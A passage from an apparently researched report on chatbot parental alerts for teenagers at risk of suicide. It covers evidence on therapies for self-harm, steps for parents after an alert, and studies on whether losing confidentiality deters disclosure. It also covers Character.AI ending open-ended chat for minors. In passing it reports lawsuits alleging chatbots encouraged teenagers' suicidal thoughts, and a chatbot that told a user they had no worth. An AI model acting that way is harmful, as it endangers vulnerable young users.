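Treatment has the best trial evidence of the four routes, but only some therapies clearly help. *Effects of interventions for self-harm in children and adolescents* (Johansson, Wilbe Ramsay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 randomized trials with young people who had recently self-harmed. The table shows some of the results at the end of treatment or the first follow-up.

| Treatment | Result compared with other care | Certainty of the evidence |
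|---|---|---|
| Dialectical behavior therapy for adolescents | 12 fewer in every 100 self-harmed; suicidal thoughts also fell | Moderate |
| Online therapy in managing emotions | 20 fewer in every 100 injured themselves without wanting to die | Low |
| Cognitive behavioral therapy | Little or no difference in suicide attempts | Low |
| Systemic family therapy | Little or no difference in self-harm | Low |
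| | Fewer had suicidal thoughts | Moderate |

Dialectical behavior therapy usually combines individual sessions with group training in handling intense emotions. The estimate of 12 in 100 comes from three trials with 283 participants, and the true figure could plausibly be from 2 to 22. Deaths by suicide were too rare in the trials to compare. Most of the comparison groups also received some kind of care, so a therapy with a weak result may still be better than no treatment.

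A safety plan alone may not be enough. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) combined five studies and found no reduction in suicidal thoughts or attempts. The estimate for attempts was too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit or serious harm. Parents still have reason to make a plan, since it is quick and gives the family a list of people to call, but it should not replace therapy appointments.

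Parents who receive an alert may also have trouble getting their child an appointment. One parent in Ewell Foster's focus groups said, "It's like I have nothing to take him to." Ewell Foster reports that 65.7 percent of the children attended outpatient therapy after their emergency visit and 32.9 percent saw a psychiatrist. Unlike those children, a teenager whose parents learn of the danger from a chatbot company has not yet seen a clinician who could refer them.

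### The first hour and the first week

Clinicians give parents fairly consistent advice after a suicidal crisis. Applied to an alert, the steps for the first hour are:

1. Go to the teenager. A parent who is far away should phone and ask another safe adult to go.
2. Ask plainly, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" Listen to the answer before offering advice or reassurance.
3. If the answer is yes, ask whether there is a plan and when the teenager might act on it.
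4. If the teenager is badly hurt or may act soon, stay with them and call emergency services or go to an emergency department. In the United States, a parent who is unsure can call or text 988.
5. Lock up medicines, any guns and other dangerous items, or preferably take them out of the home for a while. Do this out of the teenager's sight, and keep the keys where they can't get them.

During the first week, the parent should:

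1. Call the teenager's therapist, or ask a pediatrician for a referral if there isn't one.
2. Write a safety plan with the teenager and a clinician.
3. Ask about the teenager's mood every day, and ask about suicidal thoughts again.
4. Agree with any other safe caregiver on who will be at home and what should stay locked up.
5. Find someone to talk to about their own fear.

A parent who learns that the teenager was writing a story can skip the later steps in these lists. MMGuardian suggests that, even after a false alarm, parents talk with their teenager about what the teenager could do if they or a friend ever felt suicidal.

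### What commonly goes wrong

Saying nothing may be the most common mistake parents make after an alert. About a quarter of the worried parents in the MMGuardian survey did not ask about suicidal thoughts. Some may have feared making things worse or not known what to say. A teenager who learns that her parents received an alert and said nothing could easily conclude that they do not care.

Panic is understandable, but it can shift the conversation to the parent's feelings. If a mother sobs that she has failed, her son may reassure her instead of telling her about his plan. In Ewell Foster's emergency department study, more than half of the parents had at least mild symptoms of distress while they were trying to absorb safety instructions, and 23 percent had moderate or severe symptoms of depression or anxiety.

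Few parents in the MMGuardian survey said they had punished their child, though parents probably underreport this. Between 4 and 9 percent said they had reminded the child how good their life was or how much their parents had done for them. Such remarks are meant kindly, but a depressed teenager may take them to mean that she has no right to feel as she does.

Taking the phone is more common. If a chatbot has been encouraging a boy's suicidal thoughts, as some of the lawsuits allege, his father has good reason to stop those conversations. But the boy also needs the phone to reach his friends or a crisis line, and losing it can feel like punishment for what he disclosed. His father can block the chatbot and still let him call and text.

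Parents may also disagree with each other. Of the 186 parents in the MMGuardian survey who shared caregiving, 18.5 percent reported little or no agreement with the other caregiver about the child's risk and what to do. Such disagreement could be a problem for ChatGPT's alerts, which go to only one parent. A mother may lock up the medicines in her home and then send her daughter to her father's for the weekend without telling him about the alert. She should tell him, unless he is a danger to the girl.

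### How the alert could help

OpenAI and Meta both attach resources for parents to their alerts, but a frightened parent may not open them. In a Michigan program that texts parents after a child's emergency visit, one parent suggested putting the information in the text instead of behind a link. Parents who reviewed earlier drafts of the messages disliked the jokes, and several valued hearing that they were not alone. One parent in a focus group wanted more than a reminder to lock up guns, which she already knew to do.

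An alert that followed this advice might read: "Your daughter may be thinking about suicide. We could be wrong. Go to her now, ask her directly and listen. Lock up medicines and anything else dangerous tonight. Please don't punish her or take away her phone." This takes about 15 seconds to read. A link could lead to crisis lines, sample questions and help finding a therapist.

It is less clear whether an alert should include statistics about suicide. They might persuade a parent who dismisses the danger, but could also terrify one who is already acting on it. Clinical Trials Finder lists a trial in Dallas in which some parents receive safety reminders by text and others receive the same reminders with suicide risk statistics.

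Companies could also send more than one message. In *Building Toward a Text-Based Intervention for Parents of Suicidal Adolescents*, Czyz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 120 parents either to a control group or to receive daily texts for six weeks after their child's emergency visit. The texts encouraged steps such as restricting access to means of suicide and talking about suicide. Twelve weeks after the trial began, parents who had received the texts were taking more of these steps than parents in the control group, and their children's rate of suicide attempts was 77 percent lower.

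The result is striking for a few dozen text messages, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of a small trial, and the true reduction could be as little as 4 percent. The parents had also just met clinicians in person. A larger trial with 420 participants began in December 2025 and should finish in July 2028, according to Tundra Space's *Effectiveness of Text-based Support for Parents of Suicidal Adolescents*.

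Parents could also learn how to respond to an alert before one arrives. FindATrial's *Helping parents respond when a child's social media flags suicide risk* describes a University of Denver project for parents of children aged about 8 to 13. The project combines a short online lesson on staying calm and validating a child's feelings with prompts that arrive alongside an alert. OpenAI and Meta could offer a similar lesson when a family links its accounts, while the parent is calm enough to take it in.

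## Whether alerts stop teenagers from disclosing

Parents can respond to an alert only if the teenager has disclosed something that triggers it. A girl who thinks her mother might find out may write nothing, and then she loses both the alert and any help the chat would have given her. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with chatbots. In an August 2026 review, Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young chatbot users over time to see how the chats affected their willingness to seek help. The evidence on deterrence therefore comes from doctors, therapists, research surveys and schools.

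### When a doctor promises privacy

The most useful experiment is nearly 30 years old. Ford and colleagues (1997), in *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information*, played a recording of a doctor's appointment to 562 students at three suburban high schools in California. Each student heard one of three versions, chosen at random, in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised limited confidentiality or did not mention confidentiality. The students then answered an anonymous questionnaire about what they would tell this doctor and whether they would come back.

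| What the doctor promised | Would return | Would disclose sensitive information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete confidentiality | 72% | 46.5% (both promises combined) |
| Limited confidentiality | 62% | 46.5% (both promises combined) |
| Nothing | 53% | 39% |

Limited confidentiality most resembles a linked account. Promising it instead of complete confidentiality reduced the share of students who would return by 10 percentage points, or about one in seven of those who would otherwise have come back. The share was still nine points higher than among students told nothing about confidentiality, although a gap of that size between groups of under 200 students could be due to chance. The figure for sensitive information combines the two promises, so it does not show whether limited confidentiality alone made students more open.

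A teenager whose doctor says nothing about privacy may assume that the doctor will talk to her parents, but if a chatbot says nothing about it, she may assume that nobody else is reading. If so, explaining the exceptions to confidentiality could make teenagers more open with a doctor and less open with ChatGPT.

The students were also judging an imaginary doctor, and a teenager in real distress might act differently. "Sensitive information" covered sex and drugs as well as mental health. Even with a promise of privacy, more than half of the students would not have disclosed it, so other things were also holding them back.

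### When a survey warns that parents may be told

A much larger effect appeared in a study that was not designed to measure deterrence. In *Truth and consequences* (2003), Lothen-Kline, Howard and colleagues describe research that asked adolescents whether they had suicidal thoughts. The team's earlier conference abstract, *Adolescent preventive health research at a crossroads* (2001), says the project was about preventing alcohol problems and HIV. *Using The Case-Study Methodology to Teach Ethics to Public Health Students*, which appears to describe the same project, says the researchers noticed that some participants had answered yes. The project's ethics boards decided that the researchers had to break confidentiality in such cases, and the team rewrote the consent form to warn participants.

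Ruiz-Canela, Lopez-del Burgo and colleagues (2013), in *Observational research with adolescents*, report that 8 percent of participants aged 12 to 17 disclosed suicidal thoughts when the form promised confidentiality. When it warned that the researchers would share the information with parents, 1 percent did. Fox and colleagues describe this as adolescents being "7% less likely" to disclose, but the gap is seven percentage points, which makes them about 88 percent less likely.

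This result is worrying because it comes from teenagers' actual answers about suicidal thoughts when their parents could be told. But the researchers did not assign the two forms at random, so the later participants may have differed from the earlier ones. Some families may also have read the warning and declined to take part. More importantly, a teenager gains little by reporting suicidal thoughts on a survey, and can avoid trouble at home by ticking "no." A teenager who writes to a chatbot usually wants a reply, which is a reason to disclose despite the risk.

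*The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts* (2015) compared how the same 789 adults in the US National Guard answered two sets of questions about current suicidal thoughts. They knew that their answers to one set could lead to a referral to military mental health staff and that their answers to the other would not reach those staff. On the private questions, 9.4 percent reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 6.0 percent on the questions that could lead to a referral.

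Deterrence does not explain all of that inconsistency, because 39 percent of those who reported suicidal thoughts on the questions that could lead to a referral denied them on the private ones, where they had less to fear. The researchers also did not vary the order of the two sets of questions, which could have affected the answers. Soldiers may also fear for their careers, which is a different worry from a parent finding out.

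The next table puts the three results on the same scale.

| Study | Measure | More private | Less private | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | Would return to the doctor | 72% | 62% | 14% |
| National Guard study | Reported suicidal thoughts | 9.4% | 6.0% | 36% |
| Lothen-Kline and colleagues | Reported suicidal thoughts | 8% | 1% | 88% |

All three point in the same direction, but the range is far too wide to give a usable estimate for chatbots.

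### What young people say holds them back

Surveys of young people who have had suicidal thoughts support the idea that parents are a large part of the worry. In the survey by Fox and colleagues, teenagers chose from a list of reasons for not being honest about self-harm or suicidal thoughts. The most common, for both therapists and pediatricians, was fear that the professional would tell a parent. With therapists, the next most common were:

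- fear of being sent to a hospital
- fear of worrying their parents
- shame or embarrassment
- fear that the therapist would assume they were suicidal now

Alerts directly affect the first reason on the teenagers' list for not disclosing, that a parent would be told, and their fear of worrying their parents. A chatbot company is much less likely than a therapist to send anyone to a hospital, so some teenagers may still find a chatbot with alerts less frightening than a clinic.

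The survey also asked how likely participants were to tell a therapist about self-harm or suicidal thoughts in future. Those who had experienced only non-collaborative breaches gave the lowest ratings. Those who had experienced both collaborative and non-collaborative breaches were more likely to have hidden things since than those who had experienced neither. However, they did not rate themselves less likely to disclose again. A non-collaborative breach may therefore discourage future disclosure less if a teenager has also experienced a collaborative one. Prior distrust may also help explain the low ratings, since teenagers who already distrusted therapists may have been less willing to collaborate.

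In *Non-disclosing youth* (2022), McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25, half of them 17 or younger. All had had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional in the past year, but 39 percent had never told the professional about the thoughts. The most common reason, given by 133 people, was concern that the professional would not keep the information confidential.

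The paper reports those 133 as 25.9 percent of the whole sample, which probably understates how common the concern was. The questionnaire asked for reasons only from the 191 people who said they had not disclosed, and about 70 percent of them were worried about confidentiality. They could choose several reasons, so this may not have been the deciding reason for all of them.

When asked what would make them more likely to tell a professional, 66.3 percent of the sample chose a guarantee of confidentiality and 54.2 percent chose being asked. Fox and colleagues also found that teenagers disclosed more often to professionals who asked them directly. A chatbot that asks a worried teenager about suicide might therefore prompt some of the disclosures that alerts would otherwise deter.

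Neither survey shows that confidentiality would have led more people to disclose. Someone who kept quiet out of shame may find it easier to blame the therapist's rules. Some of the Australian respondents were adults, and the confidentiality question did not mention parents. The Australians' written answers also mentioned fear of hospitalization. This was the main fear in Blanchard (2017), *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy*, a study of 107 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts. Nearly three-quarters said they had feared practical consequences, mostly being hospitalized against their will, which they thought was likely if they told their therapist.

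Teenagers also keep suicidal thoughts from people who have no duty to report them. Spears and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 0 to 4, their reasons for not telling the relative or friend they confided in most about other things. Self-reliance averaged 2.64, fear of a negative reaction 2.41, and not wanting someone to intervene 1.49. A teenager who thinks they should handle their problems alone may stay silent whether or not their account has alerts. But these averages exclude worry that the confidant would tell someone else, because that item did not fit the statistical groupings.

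An older survey suggests that more teenagers want to keep health concerns from their parents than would forgo care to do so. Cheng and colleagues (1993), in *Confidentiality in health care*, surveyed 1,295 high school students in Massachusetts. Of these, 58 percent had health concerns they wanted to keep from their parents, and 25 percent said they would forgo care in some situations if their parents might find out. Even if all of the 25 percent had such concerns, more than half of the students who wanted to keep concerns private did not say they would forgo care. The survey covered health care in general and relied on students' predictions of their own behavior.

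### Students under school monitoring

Students whose schools use monitoring software such as Gaggle are in a similar position to teenagers with linked accounts. Education Week (2022) reports on a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for digital privacy. About half of the students said they did not share their "true thoughts or ideas" because someone might be monitoring them, and about 80 percent said they were more careful about what they searched for. In the previous year's research, 60 percent said they held back their true thoughts, according to THE Journal's *Student Device Monitoring a Threat to LGBTQI+ Students, Student Expression* (2021).

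These figures are weak evidence about disclosing suicidal thoughts. The statement students agreed with included a reason for their silence, and a student who had never wanted to confide in a school laptop could still agree with it. Students who search more carefully may only be avoiding looking up games during class. Schools may also use what they find to punish students, and 13 percent of the students in the 2022 survey said monitoring had outed them or an LGBTQ student they knew. A system that contacts a parent only about suicide and self-harm gives teenagers less to fear, provided they believe that is all it does.

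CDT's *Hidden Harms The Misleading Promise of Monitoring Students Online Research Slides* (2022) reports that monitored students avoided expressing their feelings online and also missed resources that could have helped them. Similarly, a teenager who avoids mentioning self-harm to a chatbot will not see the crisis line it would have offered.

### Whether chatbots are different

There are good reasons to expect parental alerts to deter teenagers less from confiding in chatbots than in doctors. A chatbot cannot look shocked, so it may feel private even when it is not. In *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of Reddit posts by teenagers and parents about AI companions, privacy was the risk that both groups discussed least. Some teenagers did worry about their chats becoming public or lacking a therapist's confidentiality. But most of the young people in the survey by McBain and colleagues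 had told nobody that they asked chatbots for advice, which suggests that many consider these conversations private.

Teenagers may also not know or remember that alerts exist, in which case the alerts can't deter them. The students in Ford's experiment heard the doctor's promise minutes before answering, and those in Lothen-Kline's study had just gone through a consent form. A boy who linked his account to his father's a year ago so he could use ChatGPT for chemistry is unlikely to be thinking about the link when he can't sleep.

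But forgetting about alerts keeps teenagers disclosing only until the first one is sent. Once a parent brings it up, the teenager knows exactly what the system does and may tell friends. A company that kept quiet about alerts to avoid deterring teenagers could therefore get one honest disclosure from each of them and few after that. It would also be misleading them about something that matters a great deal to them.

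The feeling of privacy can also make alerts a stronger deterrent to disclosure. If a teenager chose a chatbot over the school counselor because the counselor might call home, an alert removes the chatbot's main advantage. A ChatGPT user can also switch to a different chatbot in seconds, whereas a patient who stops trusting her therapist may wait months for another.

An expert interviewed for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* said that no young person would willingly use a service that logged every conversation for parents, because they would feel "like they're just being monitored." OpenAI's and Meta's systems are far less intrusive than that, but teenagers will react to what they believe the system does. A 14-year-old who hears that "ChatGPT tells your parents" may think her mother is reading everything.

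Explaining the limits could correct that impression, though it could also frighten people. One practitioner interviewed by Cha and colleagues advised against telling young people that school staff are mandatory reporters, since this would "probably terrify a kid." But many of the therapy clients in Blanchard's study wanted more information about when a therapist would have them hospitalized, and nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were reduced or controlled. The wording may partly explain the difference. A child who hears "School staff are mandatory reporters" has to guess what happens next. If he hears "We would contact your mother only if we thought you might seriously hurt yourself," he learns that he can still talk about his sexuality or a failed exam.

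The prospect of an alert may encourage some teenagers to disclose. A teenager like Adam Raine, who allegedly wanted someone to find a sign of his plans, might find it easier to let a company tell his parents than to start the conversation himself.

Chatbot alerts probably deter some teenagers who would otherwise disclose self-harm, but probably far fewer than the 88 percent in Lothen-Kline's study, at least before a teenager's first alert. How much deterrence a company should accept depends on what the alerts achieve and how much the lost conversations would have helped.

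### A break-even point

A simple model can show how much deterrence would cancel out the benefit of alerts. Consider teenagers with linked accounts who are at risk and would disclose it to a chatbot if there were no alerts. The model uses four quantities:

- *q* is the share of these teenagers who stop disclosing because of alerts.
- *r* is the share of the remaining disclosures that lead to an alert.
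- *b* is the average benefit of an alert, after subtracting the harm done when a parent reacts badly.
- *l* is the average cost of losing a chat, meaning the good that the chat would have done.

The break-even point follows in four steps:

1. For each teenager in the group, deterrence costs *ql* on average.
2. The share who still disclose is 1 − *q*, and a share *r* of their disclosures leads to an alert, so alerts bring a benefit of (1 − *q*)*rb*.
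3. Alerts help on balance when (1 − *q*)*rb* is greater than *ql*.
4. Rearranging this gives *q* < *rb*/(*rb* + *l*).

Suppose 1,000 teenagers would disclose self-harm to a chatbot that didn't alert parents, and half of them stop disclosing once it does. If 60 percent of the remaining 500 disclosures lead to an alert, the system sends 300 alerts. If each lost chat does a quarter as much harm as an alert does good, the 500 lost chats cancel out the benefit of 125 alerts, and the system still does more good than harm. If each lost chat does as much harm as an alert does good, the lost chats outweigh the 300 alerts, and the system does more harm than good.

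The table shows the highest share of teenagers that alerts could deter before they did more harm than good.

| Share of disclosures that lead to an alert | Lost chat costs a quarter of an alert's benefit | Lost chat costs the same as an alert's benefit | Lost chat costs twice an alert's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 9% | 5% |
| 30% | 55% | 23% | 13% |
| 60% | 71% | 38% | 23% |
| 85% | 77% | 46% | 30% |

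The 85 percent rate comes from the earlier worked example, where the classifier and reviewers achieved it at the middle threshold. OpenAI's real rate may be far lower. The Youth AI Safety Institute received no alerts on its new linked accounts. An unreliable system can still deter teenagers who have heard about it from helpful chats, and a system that never sends an alert does harm without any benefit if it deters anyone.

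At a rate of 60 percent, alerts would still be worthwhile in all three columns after a 14 percent fall like the one in Ford's experiment. After a 36 percent fall, like the National Guard's, they would be barely worthwhile if losing a chat did as much harm as an alert did good. After an 88 percent fall, like Lothen-Kline's, they would do more harm than good in all three columns.

How much teenagers would lose by avoiding these chats is as uncertain as how much alerts would deter them. In the Reddit study, teenagers mentioned emotional support more often than any other benefit. One wrote that a chatbot had helped them recognize that what they had thought of as bullying was sexual assault. But another described a chatbot, used as a therapist, that told the user they had no worth. Zuromski and colleagues cite evidence that text-message crisis services staffed by humans reduce distress in the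 short term, but there is not enough evidence that these services reduce suicidal thoughts. They also cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis, none of whom reported using a crisis line the chatbot had suggested.

An alert probably helps a teenager with a plan and a reasonably supportive parent much more than the chat does, but the chat may be more helpful for someone like Jordan, who had passing thoughts and needed to say them out loud. A low threshold for alerts therefore makes it harder to justify deterring teenagers from disclosing, because the additional alerts do less good on average and more teenagers have a reason to keep quiet.

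If the chats themselves do harm, as some of the lawsuits allege, *l* is negative because losing a chat benefits the teenager. Alerts then help on balance no matter how many teenagers they deter. But more deterrence is not always better, because a teenager who stops writing cannot trigger an alert. With a 60 percent alert rate, deterring a teenager does more good than harm only if the harm from the chat is more than 0.6 times the benefit of an alert.

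### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out false alarms because it counts only teenagers at risk. At the middle threshold in the earlier example, there were 999 false alarms for 1,500 teenagers at risk, or about two for every three. If each false alarm did a twentieth as much harm as a correct alert does good, the break-even point at a 60 percent alert rate would fall from 71 to 67 percent, or from 38 to 35 percent. False alarms would have to be much more harmful than that to change the overall result.

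Alerts could also deter teenagers without linked accounts, who may not realize that OpenAI has no way to contact their parents. Suppose that only three in ten of the teenagers who would disclose have linked accounts, and that alerts deter the others just as much. The share of disclosures that lead to an alert then falls from 60 to 18 percent. If losing a chat does as much harm as an alert does good, the break-even point falls from 38 to 15 percent, barely above the 14 percent fall in Ford's experiment. This is a strong reason for companies to tell teenagers without linked accounts that nobody will contact their parents.

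The averages also don't show which teenagers stop disclosing. If most of those deterred have violent parents, fewer harmful alerts go out, although those teenagers also lose the conversation with the chatbot. If most have definite plans and do not want anyone to stop them, the loss is much greater than the model suggests. The surveys give conflicting evidence about which is more likely. In McGillivray's study, the young people who had not told their professional had less severe suicidal thoughts than those who had, and fewer of them had attempted suicide (28 percent, compared with 59 percent). But Spears and colleagues found that teenagers who had told no family or friends had suicidal thoughts more often.

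Many teenagers deterred by alerts will not stay silent. A boy who tells a friend instead may be better off, especially if the friend persuades him to tell an adult. If he moves to a chatbot without alerts, he can still talk about self-harm, but his parents won't be notified. He might also stay and write more vaguely, saying "my friend feels like this," which makes his messages harder for the classifier to catch. Deterrence then lowers the alert rate even though he is still writing.

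Finally, the model covers only one decision, but teenagers learn from what happens after each alert. A boy may disclose more readily after an alert that leads to a calm talk with his mother, or may never disclose again if it leads to a shouting match. The share of teenagers deterred after six months could therefore be much higher or lower than in the first week.

### Studies that could answer the question

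The easiest study would repeat Ford's experiment with a chatbot. Teenagers would be randomly assigned to read one of three introductions: one that promises complete privacy, one that mentions parent alerts in a sentence, and one that explains what triggers an alert and what the parent would see. They would then say what they would write to the chatbot if they had suicidal thoughts. Researchers would need roughly 680 teenagers per introduction, or about 2,040 in total, to reliably detect a difference as large as the one Ford found for sensitive information. This is feasible, since the trial of suicide questions in New York high schools recruited 2,342 students. However, the study would measure what teenagers say they would disclose, which may differ from what they would actually disclose.

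A company could measure how alerts affect what teenagers actually disclose. OpenAI, for example, could keep alerts on for everyone and randomly vary how often it explains them to teenagers. Some would see the explanation only when the accounts were linked, while others would also get a monthly reminder. If the classifier then flagged fewer teenagers in the second group, the reminders would probably be deterring some of them. Turning alerts off for randomly chosen families would be harder to defend, because an alert might have saved a child in one of them. If 0.15 percent of teenagers normally disclosed a serious risk in a given week, OpenAI would need about 235,000 teenagers in each group to detect a one-fifth drop with one week of data. It would need fewer with several months of data. Outside researchers could not run the study without OpenAI's help.

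Meta's rollout offers another opportunity. When a company introduces a feature in some places before others, researchers can compare the change in each, and Meta's alerts began in four countries in July 2026, with the rest due by the end of the year. The analysis would work like this:

1. Run the same detection software on teenagers' chats in early and late countries, including chats from before July.
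2. For accounts under parental supervision, calculate the weekly share with a disclosure.
3. Subtract the change in the late countries from the change in the early ones.
4. Repeat the comparison for accounts without supervision, where no alert is possible.

For example, suppose disclosures fell from 20 to 15 per 10,000 supervised teenagers in countries where alerts launched early, and from 20 to 18 in countries where they launched late. Without alerts, the rate in the early countries would probably have fallen to 18 as well, so the alerts reduced disclosures by 3 in 18, or about 17 percent. If unsupervised teenagers in the early countries also started disclosing less, that would suggest the fear of alerts had spread beyond linked accounts.

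The comparison would have several weaknesses. All four early countries are mainly English-speaking, and the software may work less well in other languages. July is summer vacation in all of them except Australia, and teenagers use chatbots differently when school is out. The launch may have led worried parents to turn on supervision, so Meta would need to follow accounts already supervised before July. Teenagers in countries that got the alerts later could have read about them online. Because Meta AI declines to discuss suicide, many teenagers may have had little reason to disclose anything to it before the alerts began.

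A fall in flagged chats could also mean that teenagers were writing more vaguely or feeling better, so researchers would need to ask them. They could use an anonymous survey to ask teenagers with linked accounts whether they know about the alerts, whether they have ever held something back because of them, and whom they told instead. The survey should not require a parent's permission. *Understanding adolescents’ perspectives on suicide risk screening in primary care* required it for participants under 18 and may have missed some teenagers because of this. Ruiz-Canela and colleagues cite a school depression program in which the requirement disproportionately excluded high-risk students.

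Following the same teenagers for several months would be more informative, but the researchers might also alert parents. *Research with adolescents who engage in non-suicidal self-injury* explains that researchers who find that a young participant is at imminent risk usually start by contacting the parents. Some teenagers would therefore hide their suicidal thoughts from the researchers for the same reason they hide them from the chatbot. Anonymous answers avoid this problem, but researchers cannot trace an anonymous participant who is in danger. Fox and colleagues gave everyone crisis resources and a safety plan template, whatever their answers, and a survey about alerts could do the same.

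## Closing open-ended chat to minors instead

A company that stops offering open-ended chat to minors no longer has to decide which of their messages warrant an alert, or consider whether alerts will stop them from disclosing self-harm. Character.AI did this in the fall of 2025, after trying milder measures.

### How Character.AI ended the chats

The company began with a partial restriction. On the day in October 2024 that Sewell Setzer's family sued, it introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its characters, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. It later offered parents reports on their child's activity and time spent, according to *Character.AI*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. These reports covered which characters a teenager used but not what either side wrote, so a parent could not learn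 from them that a teenager had told a character he wanted to die.

The full restriction came in stages, which Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, describes:

1. On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25.
2. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks.
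3. It introduced a new age assurance system to sort users into age groups.
4. It offered teenagers other activities, such as making videos, stories and streams with the characters.

Teenagers could also still read their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*.

At first, the company estimated a user's age partly from the kind of character they chose to talk to. TechBriefly's *Character AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025) describes checks starting with the company's own tool and outside identity-verification services such as Persona. If those were not enough, the company could ask for a face scan or a government ID.

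Character.AI said it was responding to news reports and regulators' questions, and had also listened to parents and safety experts. Regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). If free conversation with an invented friend is harmful in itself, for example because a teenager comes to depend on it, then neither a better filter nor a parent alert removes the cause. But the company also faced several lawsuits and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, so it had strong reasons to act whether or not it accepted that argument.

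In Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for some of the families, said that in 30 years of litigation he had not seen a company take responsibility in this way. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law called the decision a "good first step" but objected that adults can also become dependent on the characters.

### Whether minors still get through

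SiliconANGLE estimated that about 2 million people would lose access, or about 10 percent of 20 million users. That probably leaves out many minors who had claimed to be adults. State attorneys general cite similar figures for the United States, where people had created more than 21.6 million accounts by March 2025, including more than 2.1 million with a stated age under 18. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the states think the company misclassified many other minors as adults.

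Megan Garcia said the age checks were "meaningless" unless the company explained how they would work. In January 2026, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued Character.AI, alleging that children could still easily reach open-ended chat by entering a false birthdate. The company told The Record that it had gone much further than the law required, but the quoted part of its statement does not address false birthdates. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, also says users can easily give a false age. It cites anecdotal signs that young people still get in, such as their TikTok posts about the characters.

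None of this shows how many minors still get through to open-ended chat. An outside test like the Youth AI Safety Institute's test of age prediction on ChatGPT could help. A 15-year-old who passes as an adult may be worse off than before, because she can use the same characters without the protections the company once gave teenagers.

Even less is known about where the other teenagers went. Some may have given up chatbots, and others may have moved to ChatGPT or a less careful companion app. Neither Character.AI nor outside researchers seem to have published figures on this, or on teenagers' distress after the change. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether the restriction reduced self-harm or moved the conversations elsewhere.

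### A voluntary restriction and a bankrupt company

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Two days later, 40 attorneys general warned the court that a buyer could reverse the restriction on minors' open-ended chats, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They also objected that the restriction did not cover Stories, one of the activities still open to teenagers. They wanted any buyer to restrict minors' open-ended chats and to verify age with more than a birthdate the user types in.

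*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, with a bid of more than $32 million. The announcement says the buyer is committed to the platform's safety standards but does not mention the restriction on minors' chats. The court will consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

The sale also affects what teenagers have already disclosed. The stored chats include conversations about self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and the company keeps them with risk scores for users it has flagged, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). It is unclear whether those scores measure a risk of suicide. After 42 attorneys general challenged the sale, Character.AI said it would not transfer the accounts or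 data of users under 18. But it can leave out only the accounts it knows belong to minors. If a 14-year-old signed up as a 20-year-old and told a character about suicidal thoughts, the buyer will probably receive that conversation, even though her parents never heard about it.

### Halpern's warning about sudden loss

Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, supported the restriction but warned that it could endanger teenagers attached to a character. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, she said some might feel "like their best friend just died or their boyfriend just died." She said abrupt loss had been associated with at least some suicidal behavior and asked California's health department to warn parents to watch their children in the weeks after November 25. The department did not tell KQED whether it would.

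KQED gives the example of Sewell Setzer, who became despondent after his mother took away his phone. She later interpreted this as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. His case is a reason for caution, but it is impossible to tell from one case how much of the despondency came from losing the chatbot character rather than from losing the phone, being punished, or months of troubling conversations.

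The companion app Replika offers a rough precedent. In 2023 its maker blocked erotic role-play with the app's characters. Many users wrote on Reddit that they felt they had lost a partner, and the forum's moderators posted suicide prevention resources. Replika's users were mostly adults, and the most upset were probably the most likely to post. The episode suggests that losing a chatbot companion can cause grief, but it doesn't show how often that grief leads to self-harm.

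A company spokesperson, Cassie Lawrence, replied that Character.AI was introducing the change slowly. It had consulted experts in teenagers' online safety, announced the plan widely, limited daily chat time in advance, and given users lists of mental health resources and other forums for teenagers. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media agreed that time limits were better than stopping all at once, but he wanted a longer phaseout. He also said the company should connect teenagers in distress with clinicians and teach parents to recognize dependence on a chatbot.

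Torney's second point seems more important than the exact number of weeks. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), the most common reason teenagers gave for leaving Character.AI or wanting to use it less was realizing how much it was harming their lives. Many drifted away once they had new people to talk to. These teenagers were choosing to leave, so their accounts are weak evidence of how forced removal feels. But they suggest that attachment loosens when a teenager has other company, which a time limit cannot provide.

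Halpern's concern is a good argument for telling parents before the chats end, because many do not know their children use them. Character.AI announced the change on its app, website and blog and in user forums, where a parent who had never heard of the service would be unlikely to look. The concern is not a good argument for leaving the chats open, because if a boy is so attached to a character that losing it could put him in danger, the attachment will probably be no easier to end a year later.

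The company expects to complete the sale around December 31, 2026. Teenagers whose accounts do not transfer may then also lose their saved chats and stories, during a school vacation when they cannot easily see a counselor.

### What Meta and OpenAI did

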